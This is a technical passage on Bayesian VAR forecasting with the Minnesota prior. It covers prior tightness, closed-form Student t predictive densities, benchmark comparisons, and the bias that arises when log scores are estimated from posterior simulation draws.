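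The prior mean $\delta_i$ is 1 for a series in levels, such as the log of GDP, so that the prior centres on a random walk. For growth rates it is usually 0. The overall tightness $\lambda_1$ controls how far any coefficient is likely to be from its prior mean. As it approaches zero, the data lose all influence, and as it grows, the estimates approach least squares. When the cross-variable tightness $\lambda_2$ is below 1, the prior shrinks the coefficients on other variables' lags more than those on a variable's own lags. Dividing by $k$ shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more than those on recent ones. The intercept usually gets a very loose prior.

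The scales $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the residual standard deviations from separate autoregressions for each variable. They are needed because coefficients have units. If the residual scale is 2 points for growth and 0.5 for the interest rate, a coefficient of 0.4 on the interest rate in the growth equation is a modest effect, but a coefficient of 0.4 on growth in the interest-rate equation is a very large one.

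With $\lambda_1=0.2$ and $\lambda_2=0.5$, the prior gives the following standard deviations. The last column gives the weight on the least-squares estimate when its standard error is 0.1 and the two variables have equal scales. With one regressor and a known shock variance, that weight is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error.

| Coefficient | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the least-squares estimate |
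|---|---|---|
| Own first lag | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Own fourth lag | 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Another variable's first lag | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, times $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ | 0.50 |
| Another variable's fourth lag | 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, times $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ | 0.06 |

In the growth equation of the example, the coefficient on the first lag of the interest rate therefore has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. In the interest-rate equation, the prior standard deviation for the first lag of growth is 0.025.

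Published values of the tightness are sometimes variances rather than standard deviations. Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, set the variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.16 and 0.004. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.4 for a variable's own first lag and 0.063 for another variable's first lag, so their prior is looser than the one in the table for own lags and tighter for other variables' lags. Mistaking 0.16 for a standard deviation would make the own-lag prior seem 2.5 times tighter than it is.

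Economists often apply the prior by adding artificial observations to the data, as in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020). Suppose the coefficient $a$ on variable $i$'s own first lag has prior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The artificial row then has $\sigma_i/0.2$ as both the current value of variable $i$ and its first lag, with zeros elsewhere. This row's equation, $\sigma_i/0.2=a\,\sigma_i/0.2+e$, gives $a=1-0.2\,e/\sigma_i$, which has the required mean and standard deviation because $e$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Least squares on the real and artificial rows together gives the posterior mean.

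Models in levels often include two further sets of artificial rows. The first has one row per variable, which sets that variable and all its lags to its average at the start of the sample. This favours the forecast that a series will stay where it has been. The second is a single row that sets every variable to its starting average. Both discourage the model from attributing too much of the past movement in the data to fixed trends. Carriero and colleagues found that models in levels benefited a lot from them, so a levels benchmark without them is probably weak.

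### The one-step density in closed form

With one version of the prior, an economist can write down the one-quarter-ahead density without any simulation. Let $x_t$ stack the constant and all the lags, and let $\Phi$ hold one column of coefficients per equation, so that $y_t=\Phi'x_t+\varepsilon_t$. Let $Y$ and $X$ stack the $T$ observations of $y_t$ and $x_t$ in rows. The normal-inverse-Wishart prior is

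$$\mathrm{vec}(\Phi)\mid\Sigma\sim N\big(\mathrm{vec}(\Phi_0),\ \Sigma\otimes\Omega_0\big),\qquad \Sigma\sim IW(S_0,v_0).$$

The inverse-Wishart is a distribution over covariance matrices. Its centre depends on $S_0$, and a larger $v_0$ concentrates it more. The notation $\Sigma\otimes\Omega_0$ means that the coefficients of equation $i$ have the covariance matrix $\sigma_{ii}\Omega_0$, where $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of that equation's shock. Statisticians call the prior conjugate because the posterior has the same form, with

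$$\bar\Omega=(\Omega_0^{-1}+X'X)^{-1},\quad \bar\Phi=\bar\Omega(\Omega_0^{-1}\Phi_0+X'Y),\quad \bar v=v_0+T,$$

$$\bar S=S_0+Y'Y+\Phi_0'\Omega_0^{-1}\Phi_0-\bar\Phi'\bar\Omega^{-1}\bar\Phi.$$

To get the forecast density, first hold $\Sigma$ fixed. With next quarter's regressors $x$, the central forecast $\Phi'x$ is normal with mean $\bar\Phi'x$ and covariance $q\Sigma$, where $q=x'\bar\Omega x$. Adding the shock gives

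$$y_{T+1}\mid\Sigma\ \sim\ N\big(\bar\Phi'x,\ (1+q)\Sigma\big).$$

Next, average over the posterior of $\Sigma$. Write $e=y_{T+1}-\bar\Phi'x$ for the forecast error. Multiplying the normal density by the inverse-Wishart density and integrating leaves

$$p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T})\ \propto\ \left(1+\frac{e'\bar S^{-1}e}{1+q}\right)^{-(\bar v+1)/2}.$$

This is a multivariate Student t density with

- location $\bar\Phi'x$;
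- degrees of freedom $\nu=\bar v-n+1$;
- scale matrix $(1+q)\,\bar S/\nu$.

Its covariance matrix is $(1+q)\bar S/(\nu-2)$. The log score then follows directly:

$$\ln p=\ln\Gamma\!\Big(\tfrac{\bar v+1}{2}\Big)-\ln\Gamma\!\Big(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\Big)-\tfrac n2\ln\pi-\tfrac12\ln\big|(1+q)\bar S\big|-\tfrac{\bar v+1}{2}\ln\!\Big(1+\tfrac{e'\bar S^{-1}e}{1+q}\Big).$$

Each variable on its own also has a t density with the same $\nu$, so one set of matrices gives both joint and single-variable scores.

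The factor $1+q$ accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients and widens every variable's density in the same proportion. In the earlier growth example, $q$ is 0.36/4 = 0.09. It grows when the latest data are unusual.

The t shape allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks. Chan (2021), in *Asymmetric Conjugate Priors for Large Bayesian VARs*, follows the common convention $v_0=n+2$, which makes the degrees of freedom $T+3$ whatever the number of variables, or 146 for the 143 months of Carriero and colleagues' first sample. The t density is close to a normal near the centre but differs visibly for large forecast errors. For a single variable and an outcome four scale units from the forecast, the log score is −8.92 under a standard normal, −8.42 under a t with 100 degrees of freedom and −7.10 under a t with 20. A normal approximation with the same scale would therefore give the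 benchmark too low a score in a crisis quarter, especially early in the exercise.

*Variational inference for large Bayesian vector autoregressions* (2022) starts from a t density with the same number of degrees of freedom, then replaces it with the normal density closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence to get a faster approximation.

The closed form holds only for one step ahead and for shocks with constant variance. Forecasts further ahead, and most other versions of the prior, require simulation.

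### Own lags and other variables' lags

A drawback of the conjugate prior is that it forces $\lambda_2=1$. For example, suppose growth and inflation have equal residual scales, and an economist wants a prior standard deviation of 0.2 on own first lags and 0.1 on the other variable's. In the growth equation, the prior variance must be 0.04 for lagged growth and 0.01 for lagged inflation, and in the inflation equation these must be reversed. But both equations share the same matrix $\Omega_0$, apart from a multiple for the size of the shocks, so the ratio of the two variances must be the same in both. The economist can therefore shrink lagged inflation more than lagged growth in both equations or in neither, but not in the growth equation alone.

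Economists accept the restriction because it greatly reduces computation. With a shared $\Omega_0$, computing the posterior for the 18-variable system requires inverting one 235 × 235 matrix. Without it, the general formula requires inverting a 4,230 × 4,230 matrix, which takes about 5,800 times as much arithmetic by the standard method.

Litterman instead avoided the problem by treating $\Sigma$ as known and diagonal, which lets an economist estimate each equation separately with any $\lambda_2$. The one-step density is then normal and leaves out both uncertainty about the shock variances and correlation between the variables' forecast errors, which is a serious handicap in a joint log score. Carriero and colleagues found no benefit from this version over the conjugate one.

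The independent normal-diffuse prior keeps a full, unknown $\Sigma$ and gives it a flat, or diffuse, prior. The coefficients have a normal prior that does not depend on $\Sigma$, so each can have its own prior variance, and $\lambda_2$ can again be chosen freely. But the posterior, the one-step density and the marginal likelihood no longer have closed forms. The economist has to simulate, alternately drawing the coefficients given $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ given the coefficients thousands of times.

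Chan found a conjugate prior without the restriction. The method rewrites the system so that each equation also includes the current values of the variables listed before it:

$$A y_t=b+B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+u_t,$$

where $A$ is lower triangular with ones on the diagonal and the shocks $u_t$ are uncorrelated with each other. The system then splits into $n$ separate regressions. Each one has its own normal prior for the coefficients and its own inverse-gamma prior for the shock variance, so own lags and other lags can have different tightness in every equation. The posterior has the same form, and the log marginal likelihood is a sum of $n$ closed-form terms. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods, with and without the latest quarter, gives the joint one-step density exactly, although it is no longer a multivariate t.

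The method is also fast. For 100 variables and four lags, Chan obtained 10,000 posterior draws in 28 seconds, compared with about 43 minutes for an earlier algorithm that handles priors this flexible. One drawback is that the simplest version puts the prior on the rewritten coefficients instead of the usual ones. Chan also shows how to start from beliefs about the usual coefficients and translate them into a prior on the rewritten ones, but Gruber and Kastner still regard a prior on the rewritten coefficients as a different model and cite early evidence that priors on the usual coefficients forecast better.

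Cross-variable shrinkage can matter a good deal. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) reports log marginal likelihoods for 15-variable systems with stochastic volatility. Allowing the prior tightness to differ between a variable's own lags and the lags of other variables raised the log marginal likelihood by 177 for one specification and 204 for another, and the estimates implied far stronger shrinkage on the lags of other variables. The two specifications beat a simpler one, in which all the variances rise and fall together, only when the tightness could differ, so the restricted prior would have changed the ranking of the volatility models.

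### How tight to make it

The simplest approach is to use conventional values such as 0.2 and 0.5. Anyone can reproduce them, and they involve no search over past data. But a value that suits a small system may not suit a large one, and Gruber and Kastner think good defaults are hard to find for large systems. Kastner and Huber warn that a very tight prior in a large model can push important coefficients almost to zero.

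Another approach is to choose the tightness that maximises the marginal likelihood. Since that likelihood is the product of the one-step densities, the method selects the prior that would have produced the best one-step log scores over the estimation sample. A simple case shows why the data contain this information. Suppose four coefficients have a prior mean of 0 and a common prior standard deviation $\lambda$, and that the least-squares estimates are independent, each with standard error $s$. The estimates themselves then have variance $\lambda^2+s^2$, so the likelihood is highest when

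$$\lambda^2=\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac14\textstyle\sum_i \hat a_i^2-s^2\Big).$$

If the estimates are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 and $s$ is 0.1, the mean square is 0.0375 and $\lambda$ is about 0.17. If $s$ is 0.2, noise alone could explain the scatter, so the best $\lambda$ is zero.

The marginal likelihood has a closed form under the conjugate prior, so using it to choose the prior's tightness takes little computation. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) notes that earlier researchers used the formula for a constant-variance BVAR to set the tightness. According to Chan, the European Central Bank's software for estimating BVARs includes the method. Carriero and colleagues found that choosing the tightness this way never harmed their forecasts, though the average gains were small.

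The last step of the example shows a weakness of maximisation, which commits the model to one value of the tightness $\lambda$, even zero, when the data may be nearly as consistent with others. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, proposed treating $\lambda$ as another unknown parameter with its own prior, called a hyperprior. The posterior for $\lambda$ is proportional to the marginal likelihood times the hyperprior, and the forecast density averages over this posterior, so it includes uncertainty about the tightness.

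With either data-based method, the economist has to choose the tightness again at each forecast origin, because choosing it once on the full sample would let later data influence the benchmark's earlier forecasts.

### A family of benchmarks

The term "Minnesota BVAR" covers many different models. Litterman's had a fixed, diagonal shock covariance matrix and extra shrinkage on other variables' lags. The baseline of Carriero and colleagues has 18 monthly series in levels, an estimated covariance matrix and no extra shrinkage on other variables' lags. The benchmark of Gruber and Kastner has 21 quarterly series, mostly in growth rates, with extra shrinkage and variances that change over time. A rival model's lead over one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to its lead over the others.

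The choice between levels and growth rates affects density forecasts more than point forecasts. Carriero and colleagues found that modelling growth rates or estimating on a moving window could improve density scores, but that the levels model was hard to beat on mean squared error. An economist who uses a levels benchmark could therefore credit a rival model with better densities when the gain comes only from using growth rates.

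Ankargren, Unosson and Yang (2019), in *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior*, cite several studies in which medium-sized systems of 10 to 20 variables often forecast better than smaller ones. A three-variable BVAR may therefore be an easy benchmark to beat, although adding variables makes the choice of prior tightness more important.

The steady-state prior, which Mattias Villani proposed in 2009, is another variant. It concerns the level that a model's forecasts approach in the long run. For inflation with one lag, $\pi_t=c+a\pi_{t-1}+e_t$, that level is $\psi=c/(1-a)$. Economists usually give the intercept $c$ a loose prior, which implies an odd prior for $\psi$. If $c$ has a prior standard deviation of 1, then $\psi$ has one of 2 when $a$ is 0.5 and 10 when $a$ is 0.9. Villani rewrote the model as

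$$\pi_t-\psi=a(\pi_{t-1}-\psi)+e_t$$

and put the prior directly on $\psi$, about which economists often know something. A central bank's target of 2 per cent is an obvious example.

A steady-state prior makes the most difference at long horizons. Suppose inflation is now 4 per cent and the autoregressive coefficient $a$ is 0.8. A model estimated on a high-inflation period might put the long-run mean $\psi$ at 5 per cent, while a steady-state prior might hold it at 2. The central forecasts are then 4.2 and 3.6 per cent for next quarter, and 4.8 and 2.3 per cent eight quarters ahead. The prior improves the forecasts if inflation returns to the expected level, but worsens them if the long-run level has changed.

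Ankargren and colleagues tested it on real-time US data with ten monthly and three quarterly variables, and found that it generally made the forecasts more accurate. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, uses a BVAR of this kind as one of its main forecasting models. Setting a prior mean and variance for every variable is laborious in a larger system, so Ankargren and colleagues also use a version in which the economist supplies only the means and the model estimates from the data how strictly to apply them.

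### Fixed and learned tightness compared

Gruber and Kastner's study shows how much the choice of benchmark can change a result. Its title refers to a debate over whether a few large coefficients (a sparse model) or many small ones (a dense model) best describe economic data. The Minnesota prior favors a dense model, while the competing priors shrink most coefficients almost to zero but let a few remain large.

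The data are 21 quarterly US series from the end of 1959 to the first quarter of 2020. The forecasts are pseudo out-of-sample, and the estimation sample grows by one quarter at a time. All the models have stochastic volatility, and in the main comparison they also have the same prior for the shocks' covariances. The score is the joint log density of all 21 series one quarter ahead, summed over the test period.

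The benchmark has four lags and fixes the two tightness parameters at 0.4 and 0.063, the values given earlier. The "learned" version puts hyperpriors on these parameters instead. The last column uses the horseshoe prior, which shrinks small coefficients heavily and large ones very little. At each lag length, it has a separate degree of shrinkage for a variable's own lags and for lags of other variables.

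| Lags | Minnesota, fixed | Minnesota, learned | Gain from learning | Grouped horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −63.35 | −46.53 | 16.82 | −25.96 |
| 2 | −18.84 | 7.74 | 26.58 | 23.59 |
| 3 | −7.99 | 9.88 | 17.87 | 40.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 18.45 | 18.45 | 54.33 |
| 5 | −10.48 | 7.42 | 17.90 | 41.75 |

Learning the tightness improved the score by 17 to 27 points at every lag length. Both Minnesota versions scored best with four lags, and moving from one lag to four improved the score more than learning the tightness did. The grouped horseshoe with four lags had the best score overall. It beat the benchmark by 54 points when the tightness was fixed but by only 36 when it was learned, so a third of its lead came from the benchmark's fixed tightness.

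For weaker rivals, the result depends on the choice of benchmark. An ordinary horseshoe prior with four lags and no separate groups scored −39.38, so it lost to the four-lag Minnesota benchmark, but it would have beaten a one-lag version of that benchmark by 24 points. The Dirichlet-Laplace prior, another sparse prior, scored 10.89 with two lags, beating the fixed benchmark but losing to the learned one.

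The prior for the covariances of the shocks mattered even more. The main comparison uses a horseshoe prior for them. When Gruber and Kastner replaced it with a loose normal prior, the four-lag benchmark lost 61.5 points, more than the best rival's lead. The rival's score also fell, from 54.33 to −17.25. Giving the loose prior only to the benchmark would have increased the rival's lead to 116 points, while giving it only to the rival would have made the rival lose.

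A lead of 18.45 log points is a Bayes factor of about 100 million, but it averages only 0.11 per quarter for all 21 variables together if 161 quarters were scored. The number of scored quarters could instead be 121, because the paper gives the first estimation window as 1959 to 1979 in its description of the design and as 1970 to 1989 beside the scores. The learned Minnesota prior was very competitive before the financial crisis of 2007–08, and most of the sparse priors' advantage came afterwards.

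The results do not show whether newer priors are better in general. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* cites evidence that newer priors do not forecast better than sophisticated Minnesota priors. In Gruber and Kastner's study, the sparse priors did consistently well only when they had separate groups for own and other lags, an idea from the Minnesota prior.

### What a fair benchmark has to disclose

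Readers can judge a rival's lead only if they can rebuild the benchmark. *MACROCAST*, for example, reports that its machine-learning model outperforms a BVAR in real time, and the force of that result depends on which BVAR it was. A paper should state at least:

- the variables, whether they are in levels or growth rates, and the number of lags;
- the prior means, the tightness values and whether they refer to variances or standard deviations, with the method for choosing them and the dates on which the economist did so;
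- whether other variables' lags have extra shrinkage, and whether there are artificial observations or a steady-state prior;
- the prior for the shock covariance matrix, and whether the variances can change;
- the method of computing the density, such as the exact t formula, a normal approximation or simulation.

Even with disclosure, a comparison is unfair if the economist tunes the rival's prior on past data and leaves the benchmark's at conventional values, because part of the rival's lead then comes from the tuning. The economist can instead treat both priors the same way, or report the rival's score against two benchmarks, one with a fixed prior and one with a prior learned from the data. If the rival and the benchmark differ in more than one respect, changing one at a time shows where the lead comes from. Gruber and Kastner did this with the covariance prior.

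A simple autoregression is also worth including, because even a conventionally specified BVAR can produce poor densities. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The BVARs' densities tended to be too narrow, with marked failures in the United States during the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Autoregressions and a no-change forecast with normal errors were generally well calibrated. A model could beat such a BVAR on the log score just by issuing wider densities and still lose to the autoregression.

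## Computing the score from posterior draws

The conjugate BVAR has an exact one-step density, but most of its rivals and many other BVARs do not, for example because their coefficients drift or their shocks have fat tails. For these models, the economist has to estimate the density at the outcome by simulation. The simulation error is unrelated to how well the model forecasts, and it can be large enough to change the ranking.

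The simulation starts from posterior draws, usually generated by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC algorithms step from one set of parameter values to the next and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Gibbs sampler, the usual choice for BVARs, draws one block of parameters at a time, given the latest values of the rest. Economists discard the first draws, called the burn-in, because the chain may have started in a region of low posterior probability. Consecutive draws are correlated, so 5,000 of them may carry only as much information as 1,000 independent draws, in which case the effective sample size is 1,000.

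### Four estimators of the same height

Most models have a simple density once their parameters are fixed. For a BVAR with normal shocks, the density one quarter ahead is normal. The most direct estimator computes its height at the outcome for each posterior draw $\theta^{(m)}$ and averages the $M$ heights:

$$\hat p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p\big(y_t\mid\theta^{(m)},y_{1:t-1}\big).$$

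The score is the log of this average. In the two-variable VAR described earlier, the central forecast for growth was 1.8 per cent, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.6, and the shock had a standard deviation of 2. Suppose three draws put the central forecast at 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and growth turns out to be 3 per cent. The three densities' heights at 3 per cent are 0.133, 0.167 and 0.191. Their average is 0.163, which gives a score of −1.81, compared with an exact score of −1.82.

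The same method works for more complicated models. With stochastic volatility, the economist simulates next quarter's variances for each draw and then uses the normal density with those variances. For a longer horizon, they simulate a path up to the quarter before the outcome and average the densities for the last step. To score one variable out of several, they need only that variable's mean and variance from each normal density. For models with unobserved components, Warne, Coenen and Christoffel, in *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models*, propose a Kalman filter that can handle missing observations, which gives the density of any subset of the variables. (The Kalman filter is a recursion that tracks the mean and variance of quantities the economist cannot observe.)

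Software packages use this estimator too. For a small annual model with one lag, the guide to bpvars recommends at least 1,000 iterations for the burn-in and another 1,000 for the final estimates. *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs* (2025) also averages over draws, but takes them from a fast approximation to the posterior, which avoids a new MCMC run at every forecast date. Any error in that approximation also affects the score.

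To use a Gaussian approximation, the economist simulates a value of next quarter's growth for each parameter draw, then puts the mean and standard deviation of all the simulated values into the normal density formula. This is quick, but it gives the wrong height for the predictive density whenever the true density is not normal, however many draws there are. The survey of published work by Krüger and colleagues lists Clark's study and other well-known VAR papers that used the approximation, including the one by Giannone and colleagues on choosing the prior. Krüger and colleagues show that it ranks models exactly as the Dawid-Sebastiani score does. They think this may do little harm in practice, but say researchers should know which score they are really using.

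Kernel density estimation uses the same simulated outcomes without assuming a shape. It places a small bell curve of width $h$ on each simulated value $X_m$ and adds the curves up:

$$\hat f(y)=\frac{1}{Mh}\sum_{m=1}^{M}K\!\left(\frac{y-X_m}{h}\right).$$

A common rule sets $h$ to about $1.06\,\hat\sigma M^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the simulated values. With 10,000 draws of growth, $h$ is about 0.35. The estimate is accurate near 1.8 per cent, where thousands of draws fall. But if growth is −6 per cent, only one or two of the 10,000 draws are likely to be within 0.35 of the outcome, so the score depends on whether a draw happened to land there.

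The economist can often integrate out some parameters analytically before averaging over the rest. In the growth example, the only unknown is the central forecast, and integrating it out gives the exact normal density with variance 4.36, so no simulation is needed. In larger models, this accounts for only part of the uncertainty. If the covariance matrix is unknown, integrating it out replaces the normal curves in the average with Student t curves, which have fatter tails.

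When coefficients drift over time, the score can depend heavily on how the predictive density is averaged over posterior draws. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2016) compares two averages. The simple one draws next period's coefficients and averages normal densities that have only the shock variance. The better one uses the Kalman filter to integrate out the drifting coefficients, so each normal density also includes the uncertainty about them and is wider. For monthly euro-area inflation, in a model with 37 coefficients, the two averages still differed substantially with 100,000 draws, because the simple one consisted of very narrow curves, most of them practically zero at the outcome. For daily returns on 29 German shares, the two gave nearly identical scores, because the shocks were much larger than the uncertainty about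 the coefficients. The R package shrinkTVP includes the Kalman version (*Shrinkage in the Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework Using the R Package shrinkTVP*, 2019).

### Why the log score needs stricter conditions than the CRPS

Krüger and colleagues call an approximation consistent for a given score if its expected score converges to that of the model's exact predictive density as the number of draws grows. The expectation is taken over outcomes drawn from that exact density, so consistency does not depend on whether the model forecasts well.

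For the CRPS, the averaged density is consistent under mild conditions: the predictive distribution must have a finite mean, and the chain must converge to the posterior. The same is true of the raw simulated outcomes. For the log score, Krüger and colleagues could prove consistency of the averaged density only if outcomes lie in a bounded interval and the predictive density is continuous and positive throughout it, though they believe weaker conditions would be enough. The kernel estimator needs further conditions, which economists can hardly check, on the width $h$ and the correlation between draws. The raw simulated outcomes have no density, so they cannot give a log score.

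The difference comes from the tails. If the exact density at an outcome is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.00000001, the log score is 9.2 too low. The CRPS depends on cumulative probabilities, which an error that small in the far tail hardly changes.

Their simulations test the estimators with a realistic number of draws. The exact predictive distribution was a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom, about as fat-tailed as is plausible for GDP growth, and the draws were moderately correlated. Over 1,000 repetitions, the averaged density was much better than the other estimators. On the log score, its typical error with 50 draws was smaller than the kernel estimator's with 20,000. On the CRPS, it needed 150 draws. The Gaussian approximation eventually stopped improving with more draws, as the theory predicts.

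They also tested thinning, or keeping only every tenth draw, say, to reduce the correlation. About a quarter of the studies in their survey reported doing this. Keeping all 40,000 draws was always better than keeping 4,000, though the loss was modest for the averaged density. Thinning is therefore mainly a way to save storage.

In an economic example, Krüger and colleagues forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead with real-time data, using an autoregression whose shock variance switches between two levels. At each of the 74 forecast dates from 1996:Q2 to 2014:Q3, they ran 16 chains and kept 40,000 draws from each. The chains differed only in their random seed, so the average score should be the same for all 16. It varied least for the averaged density, for every scoring rule and number of draws, and the averaged density also tended to score best. The kernel estimator's scores varied substantially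 between chains when there were few draws.

Krüger and colleagues recommend averaging the conditional densities whenever these have a known formula. Their study covers only one variable at a time, however, and they expected numerical difficulties with joint densities of many variables.

### Why the estimated score is too low on average

The averaged density is an unbiased estimate of the predictive density's height at the realized value, meaning that it is right on average over repeated simulations, but its log is too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality: the log curve bends downwards, so an underestimate reduces the log by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

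To find the size of the bias, write the estimate as $\hat p=p(1+\delta)$, where $p$ is the exact height and $\delta$ is a relative error with mean zero. For small errors, $\ln(1+\delta)\approx\delta-\delta^2/2$. Taking averages gives

$$E[\ln\hat p]\;\approx\;\ln p-\frac12\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}.$$

The bias is minus half the relative variance. The variance of the estimated log score is approximately the relative variance, so one calculation gives both.

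Gustafsson and Villani work out the relative variance for a simple case in which the shocks' covariance matrix is known and the posterior of the central forecast is normal. Let $c$ be the ratio of the uncertainty about the central forecast to the variance of the shocks, $K$ the number of variables and $M_{\text{eff}}$ the effective sample size. Let $D$ be the distance of the outcome from the central forecast, in standard deviations of the shocks. (For several variables, $D^2$ is the squared distance that takes their correlations into account.) Then

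$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac{1}{2M_{\text{eff}}}\left[\left(1+\frac{c^2}{1+2c}\right)^{K/2}\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,D^2}{(1+c)(1+2c)}\right)-1\right].$$

The bias grows exponentially with the square of the distance, because only the draws that put the central forecast unusually close to the outcome contribute much to the average. In the growth example, with draws of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the draw at 2.4 contributes 39 per cent of the total if growth is 3 per cent, but the draw at 1.2 contributes 70 per cent if growth is −6 per cent.

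The next table gives the bias and standard deviation of the estimated score for one variable in one quarter, computed from 1,000 independent draws. In the growth example, $c$ is 0.36/4 = 0.09. A $c$ of 0.5 is close to the value for Litterman's seven-variable system estimated by least squares.

| Distance $D$ | Bias, $c=0.09$ | Standard deviation, $c=0.09$ | Bias, $c=0.5$ | Standard deviation, $c=0.5$ |
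|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.001 | 0.033 |
| 4 | −0.001 | 0.046 | −0.007 | 0.119 |
| 6 | −0.006 | 0.107 | −0.213 | 0.653 |

For one variable, the error is negligible unless the outcome is extreme and the parameters are uncertain. The formula is an approximation. In Gustafsson and Villani's simulations, which used only 50 draws, it was accurate up to a distance of about three.

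With many variables, the bias matters even in ordinary quarters. The typical value of $D^2$ is $K(1+c)$, which is 30 for 20 variables and $c=0.5$. With 1,000 independent draws, the bias is about −0.24 in a typical quarter, or −24 over 100 quarters. A tighter prior lowers $c$, so shrinkage improves the forecasts and also makes the score easier to compute.

Subtracting the benchmark's score does not cancel the bias. If the benchmark is a conjugate BVAR with an exact score and the rival model needs simulation, only the rival's score is biased downward. If both need simulation, the bias is larger for the model with more uncertain parameters or thinner tails.

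### A small BVAR and the third quarter of 1980

Gustafsson and Villani show that the problem can distort an ordinary exercise with only three variables. They used quarterly US data on real GDP growth, GDP deflator inflation and the federal funds rate from 1959:Q2 to 2019:Q4, stopping before the pandemic to avoid its extreme movements. Their BVAR had four lags, normal shocks and a steady-state prior centred on 3 per cent growth, 2 per cent inflation and a 5 per cent interest rate. They used the first 43 quarters as the training sample and the remaining 200, from 1970:Q1 onwards, for scoring.

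Gustafsson and Villani looked for the overall tightness $\lambda_1$ with the highest total log score, with the cross-variable tightness fixed at 0.5. They computed the score in two ways. The first used the averaged density, which takes 200 Gibbs runs for each value of $\lambda_1$. The second used the difference between two log marginal likelihoods, an older and rarely used method that needs only two estimates for each value. Each run had 5,000 draws. They repeated the whole exercise five times, changing only the random seed.

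| Tightness chosen with | First repeat | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged density | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Marginal-likelihood difference | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Every repeat used the same data, model and grid of tightness values. Even so, an economist using the averaged density could have reported an optimal tightness of 0.30 or 0.80, depending on the seed.

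Much of the noise came from one quarter, 1980:Q3, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was fighting inflation. The interest rate fell unexpectedly, and the model gave the outcome an extremely low density. Gustafsson and Villani computed the score for this quarter 200 times with different seeds, at a tightness of 0.5. The scores from the averaged density varied widely, and most were clearly below those from the alternative, as the bias formula predicts.

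Increasing the number of draws to 20,000 helped only a little. Because of this one quarter, the estimated score could still differ between runs by 4 to 5 log units. That changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 55 to 150, enough for an economist to report strong evidence for a model that is no better. The model here had only three variables, and the problem would probably be worse in larger models.

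Fat-tailed shocks make the score easier to estimate. When Gustafsson and Villani gave the model Student t shocks with five degrees of freedom, it assigned a reasonable probability to an outcome like that of 1980:Q3, and the estimates became much more stable. However, showing that the Student t model is better still requires a reliable score for the model with normal shocks, which remains hard to estimate.

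### The difference between two marginal likelihoods

As shown earlier for training samples, the total log score equals the log marginal likelihood of the whole sample minus that of the training sample. The economist can instead estimate these two quantities and subtract, which avoids averaging densities in the far tail. Statisticians call this difference the log partial marginal likelihood, and in the 1990s they used it mostly to compare models with very weak priors. Gustafsson and Villani note that researchers rarely compute the log score this way, although Siddhartha Chib takes a related approach in recent work.

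Chib's method, which dates from 1995, estimates each marginal likelihood by turning Bayes' rule around. For any fixed parameter value $\theta^*$,

$$p(y_{1:T})=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)}{p(\theta^*\mid y_{1:T})}.$$

The two terms in the numerator usually have formulas. Only the posterior density at $\theta^*$ needs simulation, and the economist can estimate it from the output of a Gibbs sampler. The economist chooses $\theta^*$ near the middle of the posterior, where there are plenty of draws.

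For a single quarter, the same rule gives

$$p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=p(y_t\mid\theta^*,y_{1:t-1})\;\frac{p(\theta^*\mid y_{1:t-1})}{p(\theta^*\mid y_{1:t})}.$$

In the growth example, the outcome is −6 per cent and $\theta^*$ is set to a central forecast of 1.8. The density of the outcome at $\theta^*$ is 0.0000993, which the normal formula gives exactly. The posterior density at 1.8 is 0.665 before the outcome and 0.370 after it, because the outcome moves the posterior mean down to 1.16. Multiplying 0.0000993 by 0.665/0.370 gives 0.000178, which is the exact predictive density, and its log is −8.63. In a model without formulas for the posterior, the economist would have to estimate both posterior densities from draws, but many draws fall near 1.8. The extreme outcome enters directly only through its density at $\theta^*$, which needs no simulation.

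Bridge sampling is more general because it does not require a Gibbs sampler, only posterior draws and a likelihood that a computer can evaluate. The economist fits a convenient density, such as a normal, to the posterior draws, then computes the ratio of the prior times the likelihood to this fitted density at draws from both distributions. A suitable average of these ratios gives the marginal likelihood.

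Gustafsson and Villani first compared the estimators on a single normal variable with unknown mean and variance, where the exact answer is known. Integrating out the variance analytically clearly improved the averaged density at extreme outcomes. Both versions of the marginal-likelihood difference stayed practically unbiased as outcomes became more extreme, and their simulation errors did not grow.

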